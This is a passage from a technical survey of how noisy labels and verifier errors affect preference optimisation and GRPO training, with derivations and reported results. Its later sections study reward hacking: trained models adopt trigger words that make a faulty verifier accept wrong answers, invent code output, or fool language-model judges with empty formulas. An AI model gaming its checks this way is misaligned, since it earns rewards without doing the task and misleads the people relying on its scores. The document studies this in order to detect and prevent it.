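Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals on MultiPref, mainly measuring performance on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched the ordinary score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the preference strength that annotators stated, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

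Response times did poorly on MultiPref, although in simulations they let the method match ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, and Kaufmann and colleagues allowed for differences in speed by comparing times only within groups, such as responses from the same annotator. But MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons, which probably obscured how long they took to decide.

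Part of the gain from ranking did not depend on preference strength. Random rankings also beat the main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2, so the ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting by itself.

Unlike a filter, this method keeps contested pairs and gives them a small gap. It does not identify mistakes, so when one careless vote turns a unanimous pair into a three-to-one split, the method treats it as a weaker preference. It also needs several annotations per pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not test whether spending the same money on more pairs would have helped as much.

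### Synthetic flips and real disagreement

Most of these experiments add flips to existing labels and treat the originals as the truth. Random flips are equally likely on obvious and close pairs, but real errors may be concentrated on close ones. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyses this case, with flips that become more likely near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. These errors harm the order less than their number suggests. Even if 40% of the labels on a pair with p = 0.6 are flipped, 52% still favour the preferred response. A random flip rate tuned to match the total number of disagreements would put too many errors on obvious pairs, making correction look more valuable than it is.

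Real disagreement may also persist as the data set grows. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues this for subjective judgments and for annotators who change their minds. More labels give a better estimate of how a population is divided, but they do not remove the division.

Suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer, 40% prefer a detailed one, and every label is recorded correctly. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 treats part of the minority as errors and fits a 67% preference for the brief answer. With ε = 0.4, it pushes the policy towards certainty, as do UDPO and discarding the labels that contradict the majority. A test set made from majority labels would not reveal this distortion, because all these policies rank the brief answer first.

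The experiments without added flips are the closest to a test on real errors, and their results are mixed. On HH-RLHF with its original labels, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model improved its win rate by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. Flipping-aware DPO led the other methods by more than 20 points on HH_Golden when Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, but it was only 0.35 points ahead of the next best method on the original labels. On the original UltraFeedback labels, it was 0.15 points behind plain DPO.

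## Group-relative reinforcement learning with random verifier errors

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need preference labels, because a program called a verifier can check an answer against a key or run code through tests. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. Group-relative reinforcement learning, the best-known method for training on these rewards, also compares answers, and random verifier errors weaken its training signal much as flipped labels weaken the signal from a preference loss.

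### How GRPO works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of G answers and the verifier scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The training step follows (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), so it makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The full method also has a KL penalty for drifting from the reference policy, and a clipping rule that limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.

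The group mean is a baseline, like the mean residual in the pair loss. PPO needs a second network, the value network, to predict the average reward, whereas GRPO estimates it from the group. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of GRPO that compares each answer with the mean of the others and does not divide by s. They prove that its gradient has the same leading error as that of an algorithm that knows the true average reward, and that the extra error shrinks as 1/G². DeepSeek's original implementation used groups of 64. For a fixed total number of answers, however, larger groups leave fewer prompts per batch, so the best group size lies between the extremes.

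### A sum over pairs

Write gᵢ for ∇log π(yᵢ | x) and leave out the division by s for now. Expanding the product over all ordered pairs in the group gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ) = 2G Σ rᵢgᵢ − 2 (Σ rᵢ)(Σ gᵢ) = 2G Σ (rᵢ − r̄) gᵢ.

Each unordered pair appears twice in the double sum, so dividing by 2G² gives

(1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) gᵢ = (1/G²) Σ over pairs i < j of (rᵢ − rⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ).

Subtracting the mean is therefore the same as comparing every pair of answers. Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding identity for their version. The two versions differ only in scale. As *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, including an answer's own reward in the mean multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G.

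Any quantity that is the same for all answers to a prompt, such as the average reward or β log Z(x), cancels in rᵢ − rⱼ, so GRPO needs neither a value network nor an estimate of Z. The step for the pair loss has the same form, but uses a difference in residuals instead of rewards. Because the residuals include log π, this step becomes zero once the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is right. Reward differences do not depend on the policy, so without a KL penalty GRPO keeps raising the probability of correct answers until the policy is always correct. With the penalty, and without the division by s, the target is again π_ref exp(r/β)/Z.

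### Right and wrong answers

With rewards of 0 and 1, only pairs with one accepted and one rejected answer contribute. If the verifier accepts k of the G answers, the sum simplifies to

(k(G − k)/G²) × (mean g of accepted answers − mean g of rejected answers).

The standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so dividing by it leaves √(k(G − k))/G in front of the bracket. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes three popular methods by how they use the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero because all the answers have the same reward. In a group of eight, a prompt with one correct answer has 44% of the weight of an evenly split prompt under Dr. GRPO and 66% under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts training towards very hard and very easy prompts. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that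 GRPO then maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of the success rate.

The same right-minus-wrong difference appears in DPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that the gradients of DPO and of GRPO without clipping are both positively weighted averages of g_right − g_wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the GRPO objective in a similar way. The two methods weight pairs differently, since DPO's weight, βσ(−m), shrinks as the policy learns to rank a pair correctly, while GRPO gives every right–wrong pair in a group the same weight.

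#### Groups of two

The connection to DPO is clearest in a group of two answers, the smallest possible. If exactly one answer is correct, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one. If both are correct or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. The step on a pair with one correct answer is ½(g_right − g_wrong), and DPO's first step on the same pair is β times this.

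In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) took up this connection and trained GRPO with groups of two answers, although it is commonly believed to need large groups. They report that pairs retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time.

Pairs also remove the tilt towards very hard and very easy prompts. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a pair is mixed (one correct answer and one incorrect) with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected step is exactly the gradient of p. The standard deviation of the rewards in a mixed pair is always 0.5, so dividing by it only changes the step size. But pairs are often uninformative on hard prompts. At p = 0.01, about 2% of pairs are mixed, compared with 15% of groups of 16.

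#### Best answers against the rest

Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, consider the link to DPO too loose to specify a training objective, since it covers any method that pushes good and bad answers in opposite directions. They use noise-contrastive estimation instead, with the policy's own worse answers as the contrast samples. For each answer y with the highest reward in its group, their method maximises

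log [e^(s(y)) / (e^(s(y)) + Σ e^(s(y′)))],

where the sum runs over the answers with lower rewards. The score s is β log(π/π_old), plus a margin proportional to how far the answer's reward falls below the best. Here π_old is the policy that produced the answers. DPO's derivation would add β log Z(x) to every score, but this multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and cancels. With one good and one bad answer, the objective reduces to DPO with a margin.

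The method trains only on prompts where at most four of the eight answers earn the top reward. Zhang and Stratos trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.4% |
| DPO with regularly renewed pairs | 57.8% |
| GRPO | 60.3% |
| DAPO | 61.8% |
| ReNCE | 63.0% |

The lead over DAPO is small. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score by more than three points. The ranking of the methods also varied across benchmarks.

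### What a random error does on average

Let r be the true reward and r̃ the one the verifier returns. The verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability ρ+, its false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ−, its false-negative rate. The expected observed reward is therefore ρ+ when r = 0 and 1 − ρ− when r = 1, which a single formula covers:

E[r̃ | r] = ρ+ + J r, where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−.

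If verifier errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct, subtracting the group mean removes ρ+, and the expected mean-centred gradient is exactly J times the gradient with a perfect verifier. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Flipping each reward with probability ε gives J = 1 − 2ε, the factor that also appears in the robust DPO loss.

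*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model used as a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives this verifier's measured error rates on mathematics problems as ρ+ = 0.336 and ρ− = 0.162, so J = 0.502. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the verifier accepts only the correct one 55.6% of the time and only the incorrect one 5.4% of the time, and the difference between these rates is J. In the other 38.9% of cases, it gives both answers the same reward.

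Such a verifier can be useful even when most of the answers it accepts are wrong. If the policy is right 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 38.6% of its answers, and only 22% of those are correct. Correct answers are still two and a half times as likely to be accepted as incorrect ones, so the average step moves the policy towards correct answers.

The price is more noise per unit of signal. If q = ρ+ + Jp is the share of answers accepted, matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a perfect verifier takes roughly

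q(1 − q) / (J² p(1 − p))

times as many answers, provided that the size of g is unrelated to the reward. For the language-model verifier, this is about 4 times as many when the policy is right half the time and 10 times as many when it is right 10% of the time.

### Why false positives can cost more

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that random errors multiply the expected GRPO gradient by

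J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)),

where the two roots are the standard deviations of the true and the observed rewards. The result treats the group as large enough for its standard deviation to be exact. The table applies the formula to five verifiers and a policy that is right 10% of the time. The first two pairs of error rates come from the survey by Gupta and Joshi and the rest from El Mansouri and colleagues.

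| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J | GRPO gradient relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Language model | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (mathematics) | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (mathematics) | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

AceMath-7B-RM has only a slightly higher J than the language model, but it preserves more than twice as much of the gradient. Nearly all its errors are false negatives, which are infrequent because the policy produces few correct answers. The language model's main error is accepting incorrect answers, which are nine times as common as correct ones.

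With J fixed at 0.3, a verifier with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.6 gives this policy a GRPO gradient 44% larger than swapping the two rates would. Dr. GRPO has the same average gradient in both cases, but the higher false positive rate roughly doubles the variance of the rewards. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, false negatives reduce the GRPO gradient more than false positives do.

An experiment by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, fits this pattern. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the unit-test results. Gupta and Joshi list the scores at J = 0.3 as 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. False positives should do more harm when the model is usually wrong, as it was here, but the 1.4-point gap is small.

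### Rate or fate

Rad and colleagues ask whether verifier errors only slow training down (its rate) or also change where it ends up (its fate). In their simplest model, a prompt has one kind of correct answer and one kind of incorrect answer, and a single logit controls u, the probability of being incorrect. The expected push on the logit is proportional to u(1 − u) times the gap in average advantage between the two kinds of answer, which is J/√(q(1 − q)). A change in the logit changes u by a further factor of u(1 − u). With learning rate η, this gives

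du/dt = −η × J/√(q(1 − q)) × u²(1 − u)².

Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side, so there are three cases.

- If J is positive, u falls towards 0 and the policy ends up always correct, however noisy the verifier is.
- If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and the policy only drifts at random.
- If J is negative, u rises towards 1, because the verifier accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

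In the experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Rad and colleagues add that noise slows training by a factor of about 1/J, so J = 0.5 means roughly twice as many steps. But their formulas imply that the delay keeps growing if there are any false negatives. Eventually, u shrinks as 1/t² with a perfect verifier but only as 1/t with false negatives, because the standard deviation of the rewards then no longer falls to zero as the policy improves. Solving the equation for the language-model verifier, with half the answers wrong at the start, gives the following delays.

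| Share of wrong answers to reach | Steps needed relative to a perfect verifier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 4.2 times |
| 0.1% | 12 times |

Under a fixed training budget, then, a difference in rate can look just like a difference in fate.

The model also assumes that the policy gives correct answers some probability at the start, since training cannot reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. When a problem can be solved correctly in several ways, the equations predict that the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others, even with a perfect verifier. Generative flow networks, by contrast, are trained to sample solutions in proportion to their reward, so that equally good solutions stay equally likely.

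#### A KL penalty changes the fate

The prediction that the policy ends up always correct also requires training without a KL penalty. With a penalty and no division by s, random errors replace r by ρ+ + J r in the target π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. The constant ρ+ disappears into Z, and the target becomes

π_ref exp(J r/β)/Z.

Noise therefore has the same effect on the target as increasing β to β/J. With β = 0.5 and the language-model verifier, clean rewards would raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% under the reference policy to 6.9%, but noisy rewards raise it to only 2.7%. On an easy prompt that starts at 90%, clean rewards would raise it to 98.5% and noisy rewards to 96.1%. More training does not close these gaps, so the noisy version is biased by the definition used here. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO with its division by s. If J is positive, training still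 improves on the reference policy, but it settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards.

### Corrections that only rescale

If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for r and use

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+)/J

as the reward. Its average over the verifier's errors is exactly the true reward. For the language-model verifier, an accepted answer gets 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Cai and colleagues call this a backward correction, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

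In a group with constant error rates, however, it changes very little. Subtracting the mean gives

r̂ᵢ − mean of r̂ = (r̃ᵢ − mean of r̃)/J,

so every advantage in every group is simply 1/J times as large. No answer moves up or down relative to another. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 1/J times as large, then removes even this change. El Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary GRPO cancels the correction.

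Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the gradient terms by ρ− for accepted answers and −(1 − ρ−) for rejected ones, so that their average points in the same direction as the clean gradient. The average weight is then 0 for a correct answer and −J for an incorrect one, which equals J(r − 1). Each weight is the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ−, so the correction has no effect if the algorithm then subtracts the group mean. If the algorithm uses the weights directly, the constant replaces the group mean as the baseline, which also lets the algorithm learn from groups whose answers all have the same reward.

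Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training in mathematics, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. In another version, a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based verifier has rejected, to keep a running estimate of the false-negative rate. Such estimates could be more useful than a single constant if J differs between prompts. In that case, uncorrected training without the division by s underweights prompts with a low J, and dividing by each prompt's own J would fix this.

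### Where the reported gains come from

El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so for Dr. GRPO their correction could only rescale the rewards. They still report large gains. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, after training with random flips.

| Model and benchmark | ρ+, ρ− | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
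|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |

When real reward models replaced the deliberate flips, the largest gain was from 52.5% to 59.2%, for Llama-3.2-1B trained on verdicts from AceMath-7B-RM.

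The most likely source of these gains is the KL penalty, whose coefficient stayed the same while noise shrank the reward term. Multiplying the rewards by 1/J restores the balance between the two. Multiplying β by J and the learning rate by 1/J has the same effect, without requiring separate estimates of the error rates. Adam largely ignores the overall scale of the gradient, so lowering β should be enough with Adam. A developer who tunes β for a noisy verifier should therefore get most of the benefit. Comparing the correction with uncorrected runs at several values of β would test this directly.

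Rebalancing cannot explain everything in the table. At best it restores the average gradient of clean training, yet the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the model trained on clean rewards by more than five points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser. Chance is another possibility, and one of their comparisons with GRPO helps to show how large its effect might be. They applied the linear correction alone and divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which should give almost exactly the same advantages as uncorrected GRPO. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They take this as evidence that the linear correction is insufficient by itself, but because the advantages should match, the 3.7-point drop looks like variation between runs.

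Their full correction for GRPO gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over no correction, which is less than this variation. It divides r̂ by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, found by subtracting the variance that the verifier's errors would add. Unlike the linear correction, this changes the relative weights of prompts. But the estimate is poor in small groups. When a policy is right 10% of the time and the language-model verifier scores its answers in groups of eight, the estimated variance is negative in about a third of groups. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, and dividing by its square root can produce very large steps.

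Gupta and Joshi suggest that unstable updates may also have caused part of the drop in score that seems to come from noise. The main experiments left out GRPO's clipping rule, and a short test that restored it raised the score of an uncorrected noisy run by about six points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that the correction was still useful with clipping.

### Flipping rewards on purpose

Other experiments flipped rewards without correcting them. The resulting harm ranged from almost none to collapse, depending largely on whether the flips affected single answers or whole groups.

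In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics, so J was 0.2. Accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that the algorithm was PPO, and that if a question was affected, the rewards for all its answers were reversed. With 50% of rewards reversed, the model learned nothing, as expected when J = 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J = 0.4 should only have slowed learning.

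The Qwen result may reflect the model as much as the effect of the noise. Lv and colleagues also rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking the answers, and the model still exceeded 70%. It evidently had much of the ability already and needed only a weak signal to use it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four kinds of flip, all with a 10% rate and therefore the same J of 0.8. They trained two models on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The table gives the best validation reward, multiplied by 100.

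| Unit flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests, for one answer | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test, for one answer | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Flips shared by the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Several settings had only one or two runs, but for both models, both kinds of whole-group flip reduced performance less than either kind of individual flip.

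The pairwise form of GRPO helps explain the difference. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every difference rᵢ − rⱼ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages become exactly −A. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantages are (1 − 2ε)A. Flipping rewards individually changes only some differences and creates new ones between rewards that were equal. If all eight answers are wrong and rewards are 0 or 1, reversing the group makes every reward 1, which still gives no gradient. Flipping each reward separately with probability 0.1 produces a mixed group 57% of the time. If a single answer is wrongly accepted, its advantage is 2.65. These spurious advantages cancel on average, but they add variance to every step.

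Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of clean training up to a rate of 20%, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, so the confidence interval at 20% is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The flips never affected the penalty for badly formatted answers, so some correct signal remained even at 50%.

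Flipping the verdicts on individual answers does not always harm training much. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K. With clean rewards, its accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, or 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of a smaller gain measured earlier in training.

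Adam is a better explanation than Hou's, because it compensates for a gradient that is smaller overall. Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − 2ε exactly, leaving only variance. This would be true if noise only rescaled each reward, but the observed rewards are still 0 or 1. When half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without flips, so the expected gradient shrinks by the full factor of 1 − 2ε.

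The same noisy verifier did much more damage when Hou used it to choose one of 32 answers from the untrained model. This choice relies on a few verdicts, while training averages over thousands. A perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of verdicts lost 43% of that gain, and flipping 30% lost 86%.

#### More answers per prompt

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for noisy rewards, as it should if noise affects only the rate of learning. It trains Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives to the rewards and increasing the number of answers per prompt. The gap in validation accuracy between noisy and clean training persisted even with many more answers.

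This is evidence against sampling more answers per group as a remedy, but it does not refute the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which concerns the number of training steps. Larger groups make each step less noisy, but random errors shrink the average gradient by the same factor whatever the group size. Larger groups also do not change the lower target that a fixed KL penalty produces.

All these experiments used random errors. Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and a policy can learn to produce the answers that a verifier wrongly accepts.

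## Systematic verifier errors and the filters used against them

Comparing answers within a group removes some systematic verifier errors completely and strengthens others.

### Shared errors and triggers

GRPO uses only the differences between rewards in a group, so an error that is the same for every answer cancels out. With rewards of 0 and 1, the useful signal often cancels out too, because a prompt provides no training signal when the verifier accepts all eight answers.

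An error that only some answers trigger does not cancel out. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but one contains a word that makes the verifier accept anything. This answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as one accepted through a random error, but here training reinforces the same word every time. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each triggering answer gets the largest advantage when the trigger is rare. If four of the eight answers contained the word, each would get an advantage of only 1.

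A simple model shows where this leads. Let t be the share of answers that contain the trigger, p₁ their true accuracy and p₀ the accuracy of the rest. The verifier accepts every answer with the trigger and judges the others correctly, so the average observed rewards are 1 and p₀. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected push on the trigger's logit is proportional to

t(1 − t)(1 − p₀).

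This is positive as long as some ordinary answers are wrong, and it does not depend on p₁. Training therefore spreads the trigger whether it helps or harms accuracy. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, all the rewards are 1 and learning stops, leaving true accuracy at whatever p₁ has become. A rare trigger can still fail to spread if ordinary answers improve so quickly that 1 − p₀ shrinks first.

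The factor J does not predict this. With random errors, accuracy should fall only when J is negative. The verifier in the model never rejects a correct answer, so J = 1 − ρ+, which cannot be negative.

### Artificial triggers

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic verifier errors by adding known faults to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions.

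| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
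| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Gupta and Joshi describe the "python" result as a fall from 85.6% to 0.6%, but the 85.6% comes from the separate run with a perfect verifier. The model started at 20.6%, so training on the faulty rewards removed nearly all of its initial ability.

The two words did such different damage because each led to a different style of answer. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the front and then solved the problem as usual, while with "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. The "Certainly" model also kept most of its ability, solving 90.0% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% for the model trained on correct rewards. It had stopped becoming more reliable because nearly every answer already earned a reward.

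#### Advantage and starting frequency

To find out which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. They measured each phrase's starting frequency and its conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give answers containing the phrase. A negative value means these answers are worse than average.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
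|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the pattern as damage following the conditional advantage times the starting frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but do not multiply them, and the product does not rank these four phrases by damage. The best and worst results both have negative products. A more accurate summary is that the starting frequency largely determines whether a harmful phrase spreads, and the conditional advantage determines how much accuracy is left if it does. Helpful phrases can spread even when they are rare, because they appear in correct answers, and training then levels off early.

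A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" fooled the verifier 50% of the time, training was almost normal. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. The simple model explains both results. If answers with the trigger are always wrong, using it raises the expected reward only while its success rate exceeds the accuracy of ordinary answers, and on this task that accuracy can rise above 80%. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity is calculated from the perfect verifier's rewards and does not depend on how often the trigger works.

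#### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

A verifier that makes fewer errors can harm training more. Egashira and colleagues got worse results, especially for OLMo, when they accepted near misses on only one side of the true value instead of both, even though this halved the range of wrong answers that earned a reward. This is probably because a model with imprecise arithmetic is most likely to earn the reward when its answers cluster around the middle of the accepted range, which is a wrong answer when the range is one-sided rather than centred on the true value.

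False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both then improved at arithmetic, because a correct answer was still the only way to earn a reward. This would not work if the verifier rejected every possible answer to some type of question.

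The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that fault did not affect it.

Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten meant that training was mostly delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The trigger usually remained in the answers. Once every answer contains it, the faulty verifier's steps have no gradient, so only the perfect verifier's steps train the model.

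### Real judges and tests

Real verifiers have similar weaknesses, most clearly when language models are used as judges. Gupta and Joshi report that four well-known models approved short texts containing no solution at average rates between 6% and 81%. After training against a vulnerable judge, one policy gave the same empty formula in 94% of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed. Retraining the judge on the texts that had fooled it prevented these collapses, but newly found texts still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

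Other errors stay harmless because the policy never learns to exploit them. In one programming data set, weak unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. The rate of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The direction of the evidence is convincing, but the range of studies is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. Error rates measured before training can also mislead. One verifier that works without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

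Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 90.0 with real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the judges differed in how many errors they made and what kind.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key depend on the question rather than on the style of the answer. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question, so ρ− = 1 and J = −ρ+, where ρ+ is the share of wrong answers that match the key. If no answer matches, all the rewards are 0 and the question has no effect on training. If the model often makes the same mistake as the key, training reinforces it.

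Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on keys of this second kind in *Spurious Rewards*. They took the model's most common answer to each question, kept the questions where that answer seemed to be wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose 24.1 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct keys. Rewarding answers by coin flip added 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer in the requested box added 13.8. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the wrong keys or got worse.

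Shao and colleagues suggested that many wrong answer keys are close to the truth, so matching them still takes mostly sound reasoning. They also suggested that these keys reward the correct format. Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python-style code. Before training, it used code in 65% of its answers, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the rest. After training with the various wrong or empty rewards, it used code in about 90% or more. Without this training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

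#### Checking the wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each question and compared these with the keys using a symbolic checker and GPT-5. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions. They found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge in a final sample of 100.

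When trained with only wrong answer keys, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME, a harder competition, and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier one. The average drop across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. Training with only wrong keys worked no better than rewarding any boxed answer. The resulting model solved more problems than the untrained one when each had a single attempt, but fewer when both had several.

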